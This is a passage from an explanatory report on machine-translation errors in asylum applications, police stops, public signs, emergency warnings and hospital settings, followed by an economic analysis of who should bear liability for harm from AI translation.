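A Brazilian man whom journalists call Carlos fled a gang that had killed his son, and spent six months in immigration detention in California. He could not read and spoke only Portuguese. He told the news site Context that he had filled in his asylum papers with a tablet's voice recorder and a translation app. Browning's account, which draws on other reporting, adds that staff who spoke only English and Spanish tried to help. The app translated the name of his city, Belo Horizonte, as "beautiful horizon", and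 his description of the killing as "THE GANGUE DO BURACAO TO SHOOT DEAD MY SON".

Those errors are on the form, but their effect is less certain. Samara Zuza, the translator who later worked with him, thinks they led officials to reject his first attempts to get out of detention. The authorities released him in May 2020, after he and Zuza had started working together, and in 2023 he was living in Massachusetts and applying for residency.

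Browning also describes a woman fleeing domestic violence who called her father "mi jefe", a colloquial Spanish phrase. The software translated it literally as "my boss", and her application failed. The error is serious in a claim about abuse at home, but again the published account doesn't include the decision, so the officials may have had other reasons.

Claims about how common such cases are rest on even less evidence. Ariel Koren, who once worked for Google Translate and founded a collective that has translated more than 13,000 asylum applications, told Context that one of the collective's translators had found problems caused by machine translation in 40 per cent of his Afghan cases. That is one person's estimate, and the applicants who come to Koren's group may be those whose papers already contained errors. "Problems" could also mean anything from a clumsy phrase to a refusal. Koren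 has reason to stress the dangers, since her collective does the work that software would replace, but she also sees files that few people outside the asylum system see.

The developers' replies put the responsibility on the user. Google said that it rigorously tests all its languages (133 at the time) and pointed out that the service is free. OpenAI declined to comment but pointed to rules against using its models for high-risk government decisions, including asylum. The Justice Department and the immigration enforcement agency did not reply. The head of the immigration courts had warned judges in June 2023 that Google Translate was not accurate enough for official documents or sworn statements.

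Translation apps could also cause honest asylum applicants to be flagged for copying their stories. Browning describes a government tool that scans applications for shared wording as a sign of copying. If many applicants describe similar events and use the same app, their English may come out alike. There is no public evidence that the tool has wrongly flagged anyone for this reason.

### What the 2025 language model tests measured

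In 2025, Koren's collective, Respond Crisis Translation, and the human rights research group Taraaz tested newer software. Eight linguists made 655 evaluations of three general language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small. According to the collective's report, *Lost in AI mistranslation*, the answers were less accurate and less useful in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish than in English. The gaps in accuracy were widest for Pashto and Kurdish.

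But the linguists judged the models' answers to questions refugees might ask about health care, school or asylum procedure, not translations of asylum statements, so the results don't give an error rate for such translations. A model may write poor Pashto and still translate Pashto into English reasonably well, because these models usually read a language better than they write it. All three models are also well behind those on sale in late 2026.

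Some answers were still dangerous. A Farsi answer about a political refugee suggested contacting the Iranian embassy. Another question came from an undocumented person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss who couldn't see a doctor. In English, Gemini sometimes refused to list herbal remedies and stressed how serious the symptoms were, but it never refused in the other four languages. An aid organisation that tested the chatbot only in English could easily conclude that it was safe.

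The researchers also had a Gemini model judge the same answers. The linguists found 241 cases where tone or empathy fell short of the English, and the model found 159. The model never expressed uncertainty, and it sometimes credited answers with safety warnings they didn't contain. This adds some evidence that machine checkers are weakest in the languages where they are most needed, though tone is much harder to judge than a wrong date or pronoun.

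### A letter translated by ChatGPT

In a British case, the asylum seeker's own side supplied the translation. *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026) reports that a tribunal heard an appeal in October 2026 from a man who said he was a member of Egypt's Muslim Brotherhood. A supporting letter from a witness, YR, ended with an offer to adapt the text into "a formal affidavit format", which the judge recognised as the sort of thing a chatbot adds for its user.

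YR first said that his daughter had translated the letter. When the judge asked about AI, he explained that he had written it in Arabic, had ChatGPT translate it, and asked his daughter to compare the two versions. The judge found it unfortunate that the tribunal had to notice this, when the appellant's solicitors had filed the letter.

The tribunal did not decide how much weight an AI translation deserves. The judge recorded only that the opposing representative, Mr Lack, had not argued that using AI reduced the letter's weight, since it had only translated the letter and a person had been involved. Lack objected instead that YR claimed more about the appellant's politics than the appellant himself did. Another representative could argue for giving an AI-translated letter less weight, and it is unclear from Lee's account how the tribunal would respond.

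Nobody showed that the translation was wrong, so the main consequences were some awkward questions and a rebuke for the solicitors. If it had been wrong, the appellant would have been harmed, even though the witness chose the software. His side had the Arabic original, someone who could read both versions, and lawyers with a duty to look at what they filed, all of which the Afghan woman apparently lacked. But the daughter's check may not have been very careful, because it missed a closing sentence that can't have been in the Arabic.

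### Human interpreters make mistakes too

Prosecutors in the Kansas case pointed out that an officer who speaks no Spanish can't judge an interpreter any better than an app. Courts have also seen plenty of errors by human translators. When Denver police asked a chaplain to translate a suspect's rights, the defence said that he had "repeatedly omitted and mistranslated crucial words", Washburn Law reports. The trial judge found the result confusing and excluded the suspect's statements. Colorado's Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice Eid explained that the question was whether the translation had reasonably conveyed the suspect's rights. But a federal appeals court overturned a drug and gun conviction because an officer had given the rights warning in poor Spanish, according to Police Magazine (2013).

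Printed forms can also contain errors. The Pennsylvania federal judge called a properly translated form the "gold standard", but cited a Tennessee case in which the Spanish form had so many mistakes that it made no sense. Griffin cited another case in which a form used the wrong word for "search" and the consent was still held valid.

Human errors can do as much harm in asylum cases as those made by software. *Cultural, linguistic and procedural barriers to access to justice* (Durdiyeva, 2026) draws on 271 randomly chosen decisions of the British tribunal that hears immigration appeals, and on interviews with three interpreters, among others. One interpreter recalled many hearings where the court's interpreter did not speak the language at all. In one decision, a lower judge had accepted that an appellant could not speak English but still relied on his statement that he was happy with the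 interpreting. In another, a judge doubted that a man had been shot in the shoulder because his GP's notes mentioned only a "traumatic injury". The man blamed language barriers at the GP's practice, and the higher tribunal set the decision aside because of how the judge had assessed his credibility.

Durdiyeva found that applicants and their lawyers often have to spot translation errors themselves, even when they have no means of doing so. The tribunal sometimes protects applicants from the consequences of these errors. In one case it ruled that an applicant should not suffer for a mistake by the translation firm his lawyers had hired. The same reasoning could cover mistakes by a translation app that a lawyer or an official chose.

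The useful comparison is between the error rates of apps and interpreters, but nobody seems to have measured them side by side in courts or police stops. The nearest evidence is the hospital test by Feinberg and colleagues, in which the app made seven times as many medically significant mistakes as interpreters with modest training. An interpreter can also see that someone is confused and ask again in different words, while Cruz-Zamora had to say nine times that he didn't understand. A court can question an interpreter about what they meant, as the Kansas judge did with two, though neither had been at the roadside.

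A translation app has the exact text of every question and translation, whereas an interpreter's spoken words are lost unless somebody records them. If the trooper in Kansas had saved this text, a professional translator could have read it in a few minutes, and the court would have known what Cruz-Zamora agreed to. Saved text also lets people spot recurring mistakes, such as the use of "buscar" in Texas and Kansas, so that the police force or the developer can correct them for later drivers.

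## Translation errors on public signs and in public notices

In 2008 the council in Swansea, Wales, wanted to keep lorries off a road near a supermarket. Road signs in Wales have to be in English and Welsh, so officials emailed the council's translators the English text, "No entry for heavy goods vehicles. Residential site only." They received a reply in Welsh and put it on the sign below the English. According to UCSB Geography's *Lost In Translation*, the Welsh meant "I am not in the office at the moment", followed by a request to send in any work for translation.

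Welsh speakers noticed the error once the sign was up. A council spokesman quoted by the National Post (2008) said that the council took the sign down as soon as it heard about it. No translation software was involved. The council employed translators but did not show the finished sign to anyone who could read Welsh before putting it up. The journalist Dylan Iorwerth said in Bdaily (2010) that councils should use a Welsh speaker to proof their signs.

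Today an official could paste the reply into Google Translate and see the mistake in seconds. The sign probably did little harm, since nearly all Welsh speakers also read English. The council had to pay for a new sign, and newspapers abroad made fun of it.

### Osaka, Virginia and NHK

Osaka Metro, the subway operator in Osaka, Japan, began using Microsoft software to translate its website in September 2018, according to Creative Word, a translation firm citing The Telegraph. The software treated line and station names as ordinary words. In Osaka "suji" means a street, but it can also mean muscle, so the Sakaisuji line became the "Sakai muscle" line. BBC's *Translation errors force Osaka metro websites offline* lists stations translated as "Before the Zoo", "Powerhouse Town" and "World Teahouse".

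Readers posted the names on social media, where they spread quickly, and Osaka Metro took the site down on 18 March 2019, The Japan Times (2019) reported. The errors had been online for about six months. They appeared only on the website, according to SoraNews24 (2019), so a visitor who had planned a trip on the "Sakai muscle line" would have had to work out which line on the station signs it was, and might have lost a few minutes or missed a train.

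The metro's reaction may have hurt visitors more than the errors did. It removed the Chinese, Korean and Thai pages, although nobody had established that they contained errors, and sent English readers to the Japanese site. Someone who can't read Japanese is probably better off with "World Teahouse" than with a page in Japanese. A list of names the software should not translate would have prevented most of the errors, and would have needed few updates, since station names rarely change. Microsoft told the BBC that it would support "our customer", meaning the metro.

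In early 2021, the Virginia Department of Health's website had a potentially harmful mistranslation on its page of questions and answers about the COVID-19 vaccine. Google Translate supplied the page's text in over 90 other languages. Where the English said that the vaccine was not required, the Spanish said "la vacuna no es necesaria", which most naturally means that it is not necessary. WRIC, a Richmond television station, reports that a member of a state advisory group on vaccination raised the problem and that The Virginian-Pilot then reported it. By then the sentence had been online for nearly a month, according to Graham's *Carroll Foy announces proposals for stronger communication with Latinx community*.

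The department stood by the translation, saying that many Spanish speakers would read it as intended. That is a fair point, because "necesaria" can also mean "required". But the department's website later carried a new sentence that used "obligatoria" and added that the state recommended the vaccine. The original English sentence was part of the problem, because it also left out the recommendation. Nobody measured whether any reader decided against vaccination. The new wording referred to getting the vaccine once it became available, so many readers could not yet have had it during that month, and some would have heard better advice before their turn came. Anyone who did refuse it because of the page could have infected people who had never seen the page.

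The department changed one sentence in response to the embarrassment. About a month later, a reporter found that its new vaccine registration site also relied on Google Translate for Spanish, according to Graham's *VDH caught using Google Translate for Spanish version of COVID-19 page again*. MultiLingual's *Google Translate Causes Vaccine Mishap* reports that the department's other main source of translations was three marketing agencies that did not list translation among their services. Google cautions medical providers against using the free tool for medical text.

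NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, reacted much more strongly. It had used a Google system since 2020 to subtitle its live international broadcasts. On 10 February 2025, during a report on a summit between Japan and the United States, the Chinese subtitles called the Senkaku Islands the "Diaoyu Islands". Japan controls the islands, and China claims them under that name. An NHK employee noticed, and NHK ended the subtitles in all nine languages the same day, according to a newspaper report reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025). NHK's president said that the translations had proved unstable and that NHK needed to build its own system.

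Most Chinese viewers know the islands as "Diaoyu", so they probably understood the report. The error was political, and it hurt NHK rather than its audience. South Koreans made a similar complaint in 2026, when Google Translate used the Japanese name for Dokdo, an island group that Japan also claims, according to OECD's *Google Translate Mistranslates Korean Cultural Terms, Causing Controversy* (2026).

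Unlike hospitals, Osaka Metro and NHK seem to have been harmed more by the embarrassment over their translation errors than their readers were by the errors themselves, at least for a few days. Both withdrew whole services as a result, and NHK removed subtitles even in eight languages where nobody had reported this mistake.

### Free checking by the public

A sign or website may have thousands of readers, some of whom know both languages. These readers check the translation without being paid, often with the original right beside it, and can publish the errors they find. In Japan, the translator Chikako Tsuruta belongs to a group that looks for bad English on public signs and tries to get it corrected. The World's *This group in Japan is on a mission to correct English mistranslations* (2020) attributes most of the mistakes to automated translation.

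Such checking can be very slow. The Washington State Department of Licensing offered Spanish on its automated phone line, but callers who chose it heard an AI voice speaking English with a strong Spanish accent, with only the numbers in Spanish. Maya Edwards and her Mexican husband noticed the error in the summer of 2025 and found it hilarious. When she called again in February 2026, nothing had changed, so she posted a TikTok video that drew about 2 million views. The department apologised and announced a fix within days, according to Newsday (2026).

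The department blamed a configuration change that its staff had made while adding languages, StateScoop reports; the software had not mistranslated anything. Anyone who dialled the number and pressed 2 would have noticed the problem, whether or not they spoke Spanish. "It is more surprising to me that nobody checked it," Edwards told Spokane Public Radio (*Couple asks WA DOL for Spanish speaker and gets a recording*, 2026). Presumably many Spanish speakers with no English also called during those months, and they had more reason to complain than Edwards did but fewer ways to do it.

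In February 2024, Minnesota's Department of Human Services posted a reminder on Facebook asking people with public health insurance to update their addresses, with versions in five languages. Bee Vang-Moua, who directs the Hmong language programme at the University of Minnesota, wrote that no Hmong elder would understand the Hmong version. Dozens of people joined the criticism, and the department replaced that version. According to Sahan Journal (2024), the department had posted the same text four times since December 2022 without hearing any criticism.

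The Somali version also had a serious error. Its most prominent line was meant to warn readers not to risk a gap in health insurance, but it told them not to endanger the insurance "with holes". The department knew about the error but left the linked Somali page uncorrected because it couldn't find a Somali speaker on its staff. It had dealt with the Hmong first because more people complained about it. The department said that an outside translation firm had produced the Hmong text and that it did not use Google Translate. The firm's methods are unknown, so machine error has not been established. But a reader who missed the message could have lost health insurance.

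| Notice | Cause of the error | Who raised it | How long it had been there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka Metro website | Microsoft software | Readers on social media | About six months |
| Virginia vaccine page | Google Translate | A member of a state advisory group | Nearly a month |
| NHK subtitles | Google software | An NHK employee | Less than a day |
| Washington phone line | Staff configuration | A caller with a TikTok account | At least five months |
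| Minnesota Hmong post | Outside translation firm | A university Hmong teacher | First posted 14 months earlier |
| Monmouthshire street sign | Unknown | Someone who complained to the council | Probably over ten years |

The last of these is a minor error on a Welsh street sign for Springfield Road, which used the word for the season spring, as described in Herald.Wales' *Monmouthshire Council to fix decade-old error in Welsh street name*. The table can't show how many errors remain unnoticed, because a case reaches the news only after someone spots it.

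It is also often hard to tell whether software was responsible. In 2024, a board on an Indian train gave the place name Hatia as a Malayalam word for murder, and people online blamed Google Translate. A railway official said only that somebody had confused the name with "hatya", the Hindi word for murder, according to Business Today (2024).

### Why nobody sues over a sign

If, hypothetically, a badly translated notice wastes 50 cents' worth of time for each of 10,000 readers, the total loss is $5,000. That is more than 200 times the $24 that a translation firm in Washington State charges to machine-translate and check a short text. Nobody goes to court over 50 cents, so the organisation that put up the notice learns of the harm only if a reader is annoyed or amused enough to complain or publicise it.

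Checking translations is better value here than in a hospital, where each review helps one family. Skipping the check is hard to justify for a sign that will stand for 20 years. Websites are more difficult because they change often and the software offers so many languages. At $24 per language, checking one short page in the 90 languages on Virginia's site would cost about $2,160, and someone would have to repeat the check whenever the English changed. Some of those languages may have no readers in Virginia. A health department could reasonably check Spanish and a few other languages and leave the remaining machine translations unchecked.

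Canada's civil servants use an in-house tool called GCtranslate, which had translated about 380 million words by the end of June 2026, according to the Translation Bureau's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026*. At 10 cents a word, the low end of the Washington State price, having people check all of that would cost about $38 million. Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026) tells staff to review the output carefully. It also strongly recommends consulting the government's human translators about high-visibility text or text where an error could affect safety, but leaves staff to judge which texts those are.

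### Warnings and emergency alerts

By the time a passer-by spots a mistake in a flood warning, it may well be too late. In August 2024 New York City sent drones over flood-prone neighbourhoods in four boroughs to warn residents about a storm. The English message told people in basement and ground-floor flats to be ready to leave. Listeners could make out little of the Spanish that followed beyond "preparado para evacuar" (prepared to evacuate), according to Gothamist's *NYC's talking drones can’t speak Spanish (yet)* (2024).

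The city's emergency management commissioner, Zach Iscol, said that the written translation was fine and blamed the computer-generated recording. He posted the full Spanish text online. ABC News' *Drones warned New York City residents about storm flooding* reports that 11 people drowned in basement homes in the city in 2021. A Spanish speaker in a basement who heard the drone would have had to find Iscol's post to learn what the warning meant. Unlike a professional review of the written text, playing the recording to one Spanish speaker before take-off would have prevented this.

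Even a good word-for-word translation can fail. Yoksoulian (2026) describes an earlier disaster in an American town where many people spoke only Spanish. The one Spanish-language radio station broadcast a literal translation of the National Weather Service's warning, but it did not get the message across because "warning" has no exact Spanish equivalent. The Weather Service uses "watch" when dangerous weather is possible and "warning" when it is happening or about to happen. Ordinary Spanish words for a warning don't make that distinction.

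The National Weather Service now uses AI to translate many of its forecasts and warnings. It works with Lilt, a translation company whose models learn from professional translators and the agency's own bilingual forecasters. The agency says forecasters issue the text in English and the software automatically produces a translation, which appears almost at once. The process it describes does not include a person reading each translation before the public sees it.

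Bilingual forecasters used to spend up to an hour translating a single product, and the AI system takes 5 to 7 minutes for some products, according to Trujillo-Falcón, who works on the project (University of Illinois, 2026). More than 30 local offices use the system, and since the 2025 season the National Hurricane Center has issued AI-translated Spanish advisories for all Atlantic and Pacific hurricanes. Trujillo-Falcón also cites accuracy scores above 95 per cent, but such scores usually measure how closely the machine's wording matches a human translation. A sentence that dropped the "not" from "do not drive through flood water" could still score well.

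The agency has also asked the public to help check its translations. It ran the translation website as an experiment and invited comments until the end of 2025, according to the National Weather Service's *Soliciting Comments through December 31, 2025 on the Experimental NWS Translation Website*. The site then offered Spanish, simplified Chinese, Samoan, Vietnamese and French. Comments can improve later warnings, especially if the same phrase is repeatedly mistranslated, but they don't help people reading the current one.

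The time available to check a translation depends on the type of danger. The hurricane centre normally updates its advisories every six hours, so a bilingual forecaster could spend ten minutes checking each one, and the delay would do little harm. A tornado warning may give people only about ten minutes to take shelter, so the realistic choice is between an unchecked translation and none.

Many readers lost automated translations when the Lilt contract lapsed at the end of March 2025. The service returned on 28 April, and in the meantime flash floods hit parts of Louisiana, according to Grist, an environmental news site. The contract was worth nearly $6 million over five years, Miami New Times reports, or about $1.2 million a year. Some 68 million people in the United States speak a language other than English at home, according to OPB (2025), so the cost is less than 2 cents a year for each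 of them. Many also read English, but saving a single life every few years would justify the expense. Even allowing for some errors, switching the software off was almost certainly worse for these readers than leaving it on.

Local officials also improvise, though the argument for speed is weaker in their case. After Hurricane Isaias reached the Gulf Coast in October 2026, an emergency manager in Alabama published a graphic, made with a chatbot, of where the storm's worst winds might strike. A meteorologist noticed that it was wrong. Bittle (2026) reports in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* that most emergency agencies forbid staff to use generative AI but that experts think many do anyway. The graphic was in English and thousands of people could read it, yet it still took a specialist to see the error. If the manager had also run the text through a translator, Spanish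 readers would have received the chatbot's mistake plus any that the translation added.

Detroit sent alerts about heat and air quality out for translation, but conditions had changed so much by the time the translations came back that they were useless, according to BridgeDetroit. The city decided to switch to templates that translators prepare in advance and staff can quickly adapt. This gives translators time to check the wording properly before an emergency. Templates suit messages in which only the place and time change, such as orders to boil water. They are less useful for unforeseen events such as a chemical fire, and staff who can't read Bengali may still enter the wrong street in a Bengali template.

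## Who should pay: the economics of liability

A hospital saves about $24 by sending out a page unreviewed, and a family may be harmed as a result. One remedy is to make either the hospital or the developer of the software that made the error compensate the family. The hospital could have prevented the harm by paying a reviewer, and the developer could have prevented it by building better software. But a rule that makes one of them more careful can make the other less careful.

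Most economic models of this problem use strict liability, under which the liable party pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. Under negligence, the main alternative, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care.

### Products whose users injure other people

A lawnmower can throw a stone into the eye of a neighbour who neither bought nor used it. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2004) works out who should pay in such cases. The manufacturer can build a safer mower and the user can mow more carefully, so a good rule has to encourage both.

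Hay and Spier conclude that users alone should be liable if they can afford to pay for all the harm they cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that a guard adds $20 to the price of a mower and prevents an average of $30 in injuries. Liable users will want the guard, and manufacturers will compete to supply it without anybody suing them. Users will also mow carefully, and people who would get little use out of a mower won't buy one, because they would be paying for the injuries as well as the machine.

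The argument fails when users can't pay. Someone with $1,000 in savings who blinds a neighbour loses at most $1,000, however large the award. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof. Users who expect to pay only $3 of the $30 won't spend $20 on the guard. Hay and Spier propose residual liability, under which the user pays as much as possible and the manufacturer pays the rest. The manufacturer then expects to pay $27 per mower, so it fits the guard. Users still mow less carefully than they should, because no rule can make them pay more than they have.

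Hospitals usually have money or insurance. However, Hay and Spier note that wealthy users behave much like users who can't pay if victims are unlikely to hold them responsible. A hospital is in that position when its patients can't tell that a page is wrong. Residual liability does little about this. Google or Microsoft would have to cover a $10,000 award against a penniless user, but if a family never finds out that the dose was wrong, there is no award to cover. The rule would mostly help people injured by buyers with little money, such as small charities, and only after somebody had traced the injury to the translation.

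### How residual liability can backfire

Residual liability can also drive away harmless customers while harmful ones stay. In Hay and Spier's example, a product costs $10 to make. Out of every 100 customers, 99 do no harm and value it at $12.99. The other one does $300 of harm, can't pay for any of it, and values the product at $310.01.

If only users are liable, competition holds the price at $10 and all 100 customers buy. They gain $596.02 in total, and after subtracting the $300 of harm one of them causes, society is $296.02 better off. If manufacturers have to cover the harm, they need to charge $13 to break even. That is one cent more than the 99 harmless customers will pay, so they don't buy. The price then has to rise to $310, only the harmful customer still buys, and society gains one cent.

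The numbers are deliberately extreme, but they illustrate a general result. Residual liability can do more harm than good when harmless users are quicker than harmful ones to give up the product as its price rises. When harmful users are quicker to give it up, residual liability works better than making only users liable.

Translation software may well be a bad case for making the developer liable. Most people who use Google Translate are presumably reading menus, messages and websites, and many would stop if they had to pay. A hospital with no other way to talk to a Somali-speaking family would probably pay more. If Google had to cover the harm from translation errors in hospitals and couldn't tell a nurse from a tourist, it might charge everyone, block medical text or drop its weakest languages. It can tell them apart when a hospital has a business account, but many staff use their own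 phones.

A similar problem arises when some users can pay damages and others can't. Manufacturers would like to charge the second group more, to cover their liability, but those users can pretend to be in the first. In Hay and Spier's model, manufacturers respond by selling the solvent users a product with more safety features than are worth having, at a price that deters the others. For translation, this might mean a "clinical edition" that large hospitals buy mainly to avoid sharing the cost of small clinics' mistakes. Whether residual liability is still worthwhile depends on how many users can't pay.

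The case for making solvent users liable also depends on users being able to see how safe a product is before they buy it. A hospital buying an AI translation tool can't see how good its Somali is the way a shopper can see the guard on a mower.

### When a liable buyer checks

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) drops that assumption and adds a decision about whether to check the AI. A buyer, such as a doctor or an engineer, is considering an action that would bring a gain of V. With probability q, the action would do harm H to other people. The AI recommends for or against it. With probability p, the AI has sound information and answers correctly. Otherwise it guesses and is right half the time. The share of correct answers is therefore (1 + p)/2, which is higher than p.

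The buyer can pay k to check the output. If the output is a guess, the check reveals this with probability m. If the action does harm, the buyer also suffers a loss d from guilt and damage to its reputation, regardless of who pays the damages.

Suppose V = 1, H = 4, q = 0.5, d = 0, k = 0.2 and m = 0.6. Without advice, the buyer should not act, because the gain is 1 and the average harm is 2. Now suppose p is 0.6 and the AI has recommended going ahead 100 times. Sixty of those recommendations rest on sound information and 40 are guesses, 20 of which are wrong. Acting on all 100 brings a gain of 100 and causes 80 in harm, for a net gain of 20.

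Checking all 100 costs 20 and finds 24 of the guesses, half of them wrong. The buyer drops those and acts on the other 76, of which 8 are wrong. The gain is 76, the harm is 32 and the checks cost 20, which leaves 24, so checking is slightly better. Repeating the calculation at other levels of accuracy gives the following results.

| p | Share of outputs that are right | Net gain per 100, unchecked | Net gain per 100, checked | Best choice |
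|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 70% | –20 | –4 | Don't act |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0 | 10 | Check |
| 0.6 | 80% | 20 | 24 | Check |
| 0.7 | 85% | 40 | 38 | Trust the output |
| 0.8 | 90% | 60 | 52 | Trust the output |

For each output, acting unchecked is worth 2p – 1 and checking first is worth 1.4p – 0.6. Checking is best when p is between 0.43 and 0.67. Below that range both options are worth less than zero, and above it acting unchecked is worth more. If m were below 0.4, checking would never be worthwhile, because it would miss too many guesses to justify its cost.

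These figures include the harm to other people, so a buyer that has to pay for all of that harm faces the same figures and makes the best choice in every row. If only the developer is liable, the buyer gains 1 each time it acts and loses nothing when somebody gets hurt. A check would cost 0.2 and could only stop the buyer from taking an action it gains from, so it never checks. At p = 0.6, this raises the harm per 100 recommendations from 32 to 80.

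At p = 0.4, the developer would owe 120 in damages for every 100 recommendations, and the buyer would gain only 100 from acting on them. The developer couldn't charge enough to cover the damages, so it would stop selling. Developer liability therefore keeps very poor software off the market, as long as victims sue.

In this example, conscience could replace liability only if it were very strong. A buyer that pays no damages starts checking only if d is at least 3, or three-quarters of the harm to the victims. Similarly, a buyer that pays part of the damages never checks if it bears less than 75 per cent of the harm, and one that bears 90 per cent checks when p is between 0.39 and 0.58. These thresholds depend on the invented numbers, but they show that a law making hospitals liable might achieve little if only one injury in 50 led to a payment.

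### Who has a reason to improve the software

The case for making the buyer liable weakens when the developer has to decide how much to spend on accuracy. De Chiara and colleagues assume that everybody knows the general state of the technology, which they call p₀, but only the developer knows how much it has spent to improve its own product.

Suppose a hospital is liable and the developer is not. The hospital would pay more for a system that performs better in Somali if it could recognise one. Since it can't, the developer gets the same price however much it spends on Somali. The hospital knows this and expects no more than p₀, so the developer invests nothing and p stays at p₀.

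A liable developer has a reason to invest in accuracy because every improvement reduces the damages it pays. In the example, the AI wrongly recommends going ahead in (1 – p)/4 of all uses, and each mistake causes harm of 4, so the developer expects to pay 1 – p per use. Raising p from 0.7 to 0.8 saves it 0.1 per use. If the buyer checks, the same improvement saves only 0.04, because the checks would have caught most of the mistakes anyway. Buyers who are good at checking can therefore end up with less accurate software.

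Making the buyer liable produces the right amount of checking, while making the developer liable produces investment in accuracy. Above p = 0.67, even a liable buyer trusts the output without checking it, so shifting liability to the developer improves accuracy without reducing checks. This is why De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may shift from buyer liability to developer liability as the technology improves.

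The change should come slightly before buyers would stop checking. If the example here uses De Chiara and colleagues' illustrative formula for the cost of accuracy, a liable developer would raise p by about 0.04, and the two rules are equally good when p₀ is about 0.60. Above that, the extra accuracy is worth more than the checks.

Other models disagree about how liability should change as AI improves. Mao, Huang and Shen (2026), in *Optimal Liability Design for Medical AI*, find that as medical AI becomes more accurate, the best level of liability may fall steadily or may rise and then fall, depending on how uncertain the results of standard treatment are.

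For translation, the argument suggests making the developer liable in languages such as Spanish, where reviewers would find few errors, and the buyer liable in languages where they would still find many. A court or legislature would need to know which languages belong in each group, and these change with every new model. But if it had good accuracy figures for each language, hospitals could have them too. De Chiara and colleagues show that when buyers can observe accuracy, making them liable produces both the right checks and the right investment. Reliable published tests would therefore remove the main argument for making the developer liable.

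### Paying only if the buyer failed to check

De Chiara and colleagues find that buyers check too much under a compromise that makes the buyer liable if it didn't check and the developer liable if it did. In the example, a buyer should stop checking once p reaches 0.67. Under the compromise it would continue until p reached 0.86, because each check also protects it from a lawsuit.

That figure assumes that a court can see what the check found. If the court can see only that a check took place, the buyer in this example checks until p reaches 0.90 and then acts whatever the result, so the check protects only the buyer. A hospital could do something similar by back-translating every Somali page, filing the printout and sending the page anyway. A signature from a qualified translator who had read both versions would be harder to fake, though a rushed translator can sign without reading carefully.

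Chopard and Musy (2025), in *Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions*, are more optimistic. In their model of health care, it is optimal either to hold the developer strictly liable and users liable when they are at fault, or to hold the physician alone liable. The first rule depends on a court being able to tell whether the physician was at fault. With translation, that could be fairly easy if fault means sending out a dose that no qualified person had read, but much harder if it means reading a back-translation carelessly.

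The developer and the buyer can also divide the cost by contract. Microsoft has promised to protect paying customers who are sued for copyright infringement over material its AI produced, and De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise commits the developer to investing in better software. A translation developer could offer to pay for injuries in the languages it had tested most thoroughly, and a hospital could learn from the list which languages those were. But many developers instead try to shift responsibility to users by telling them to verify the output, and staff who use a free app have nobody to negotiate with.

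### Buyers who trust the software too much

All of this assumes that the buyer knows roughly how accurate the software is, even if it can't see what the developer spent. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, study what happens when the buyer overestimates that accuracy. They agree that the buyer should bear all the liability if it has no such bias.

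In this model, the buyer's incentive to take care is proportional to the error rate it expects. If the software is right 90 per cent of the time and the buyer believes the figure is 95 per cent, it expects half as many errors as there are. Even with full liability, its incentive is then half of what it should be. If the true figure is 99 per cent and the buyer believes it is 99.8 per cent, it expects only a fifth of the errors. An overestimate of a given size therefore weakens the incentive proportionally more when the software is more accurate.

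The developer can profit when buyers misjudge the software's accuracy, because the price it can charge depends on how accurate they think it is. The developer spends too much on accuracy if buyers' confidence rises faster than accuracy does, and too little if it rises more slowly. Underspending seems more likely for translation into languages that the buyer can't read. Readers tend to judge a translation by how smooth it is, so a developer may gain more from making its Somali translations fluent than from making them correct.

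Making the developer bear part of the liability can help, but the buyer then has less at stake and so takes less care. The developer also changes how accurate the software is, and if accuracy falls, the buyer takes more care. Obidzinski and Oytana derive the conditions under which sharing liability is an improvement overall. To apply them, a legislator would need to know how far users overestimate each product and how their confidence responds to real improvements. The British survey described earlier shows that users are confident, but not how far they overestimate the software.

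Negligence might be a simpler answer. A court would set a minimum accuracy, and the developer would pay if its product fell below it. *Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2022), an earlier version of the 2025 paper, found that this generally gave the best possible result. The 2025 paper is more cautious because courts may not know what the minimum should be, developers may not be able to predict what courts will decide, and establishing how much work a developer did is expensive. A minimum also doesn't stop a developer from spending too much on accuracy.

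The first three difficulties are smaller for translation software than for most AI, because bilingual graders can score it before it harms anyone. A court could therefore compare a product's score with a published minimum for each language without examining the company's internal practices. Somebody would still have to choose the minimums, and the Seattle and Boston teams would probably have chosen different ones.

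Another of their assumptions, that the AI and the buyer supply different information, only partly fits translation. For example, the AI predicts whether a patient has cancer and the doctor judges whether treatment would help that patient. A clinician who can't read Somali has nothing to add about the wording of a translated page, but can still judge how much harm a mistake could do, and decide that an insulin dose needs a reviewer and a clinic's opening hours don't. Liability could encourage clinicians to take that sort of care even when they can't check the translation themselves.

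Some buyers make the opposite mistake and trust the software too little. Obidzinski and Oytana expect such buyers to take more care than necessary or refuse to use the software at all. NHK may have trusted its machine subtitles too little when it gave them up over one wrong name.

### Damages larger than the harm

If only one injured family in 50 receives compensation, a court could in principle award 50 times the actual loss, so that a hospital would pay for the full harm on average. Extra damages could also offset automation bias, because a buyer that expects only half of the errors would take the right amount of care if it had to pay double.

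Multiplying damages by 50 has serious practical problems. One family with a $1,000 emergency bill would receive $50,000, and the other 49 harmed families would receive nothing. A small clinic might not have $50,000, so some buyers would again be unable to pay a judgment. The court would also have to know that only one in 50 families recovers damages, and nobody has measured that rate.

Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, argue for damages above the actual harm for a different reason. They consider products such as self-driving cars, where the manufacturer decides how much control to give the AI. Some accidents would do more harm than any company could pay for, so full liability for them is impractical, and manufacturers give the AI too much control. Setting damages above the actual harm for ordinary accidents can discourage this, and society can be better off even if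 the company does less research as a result.

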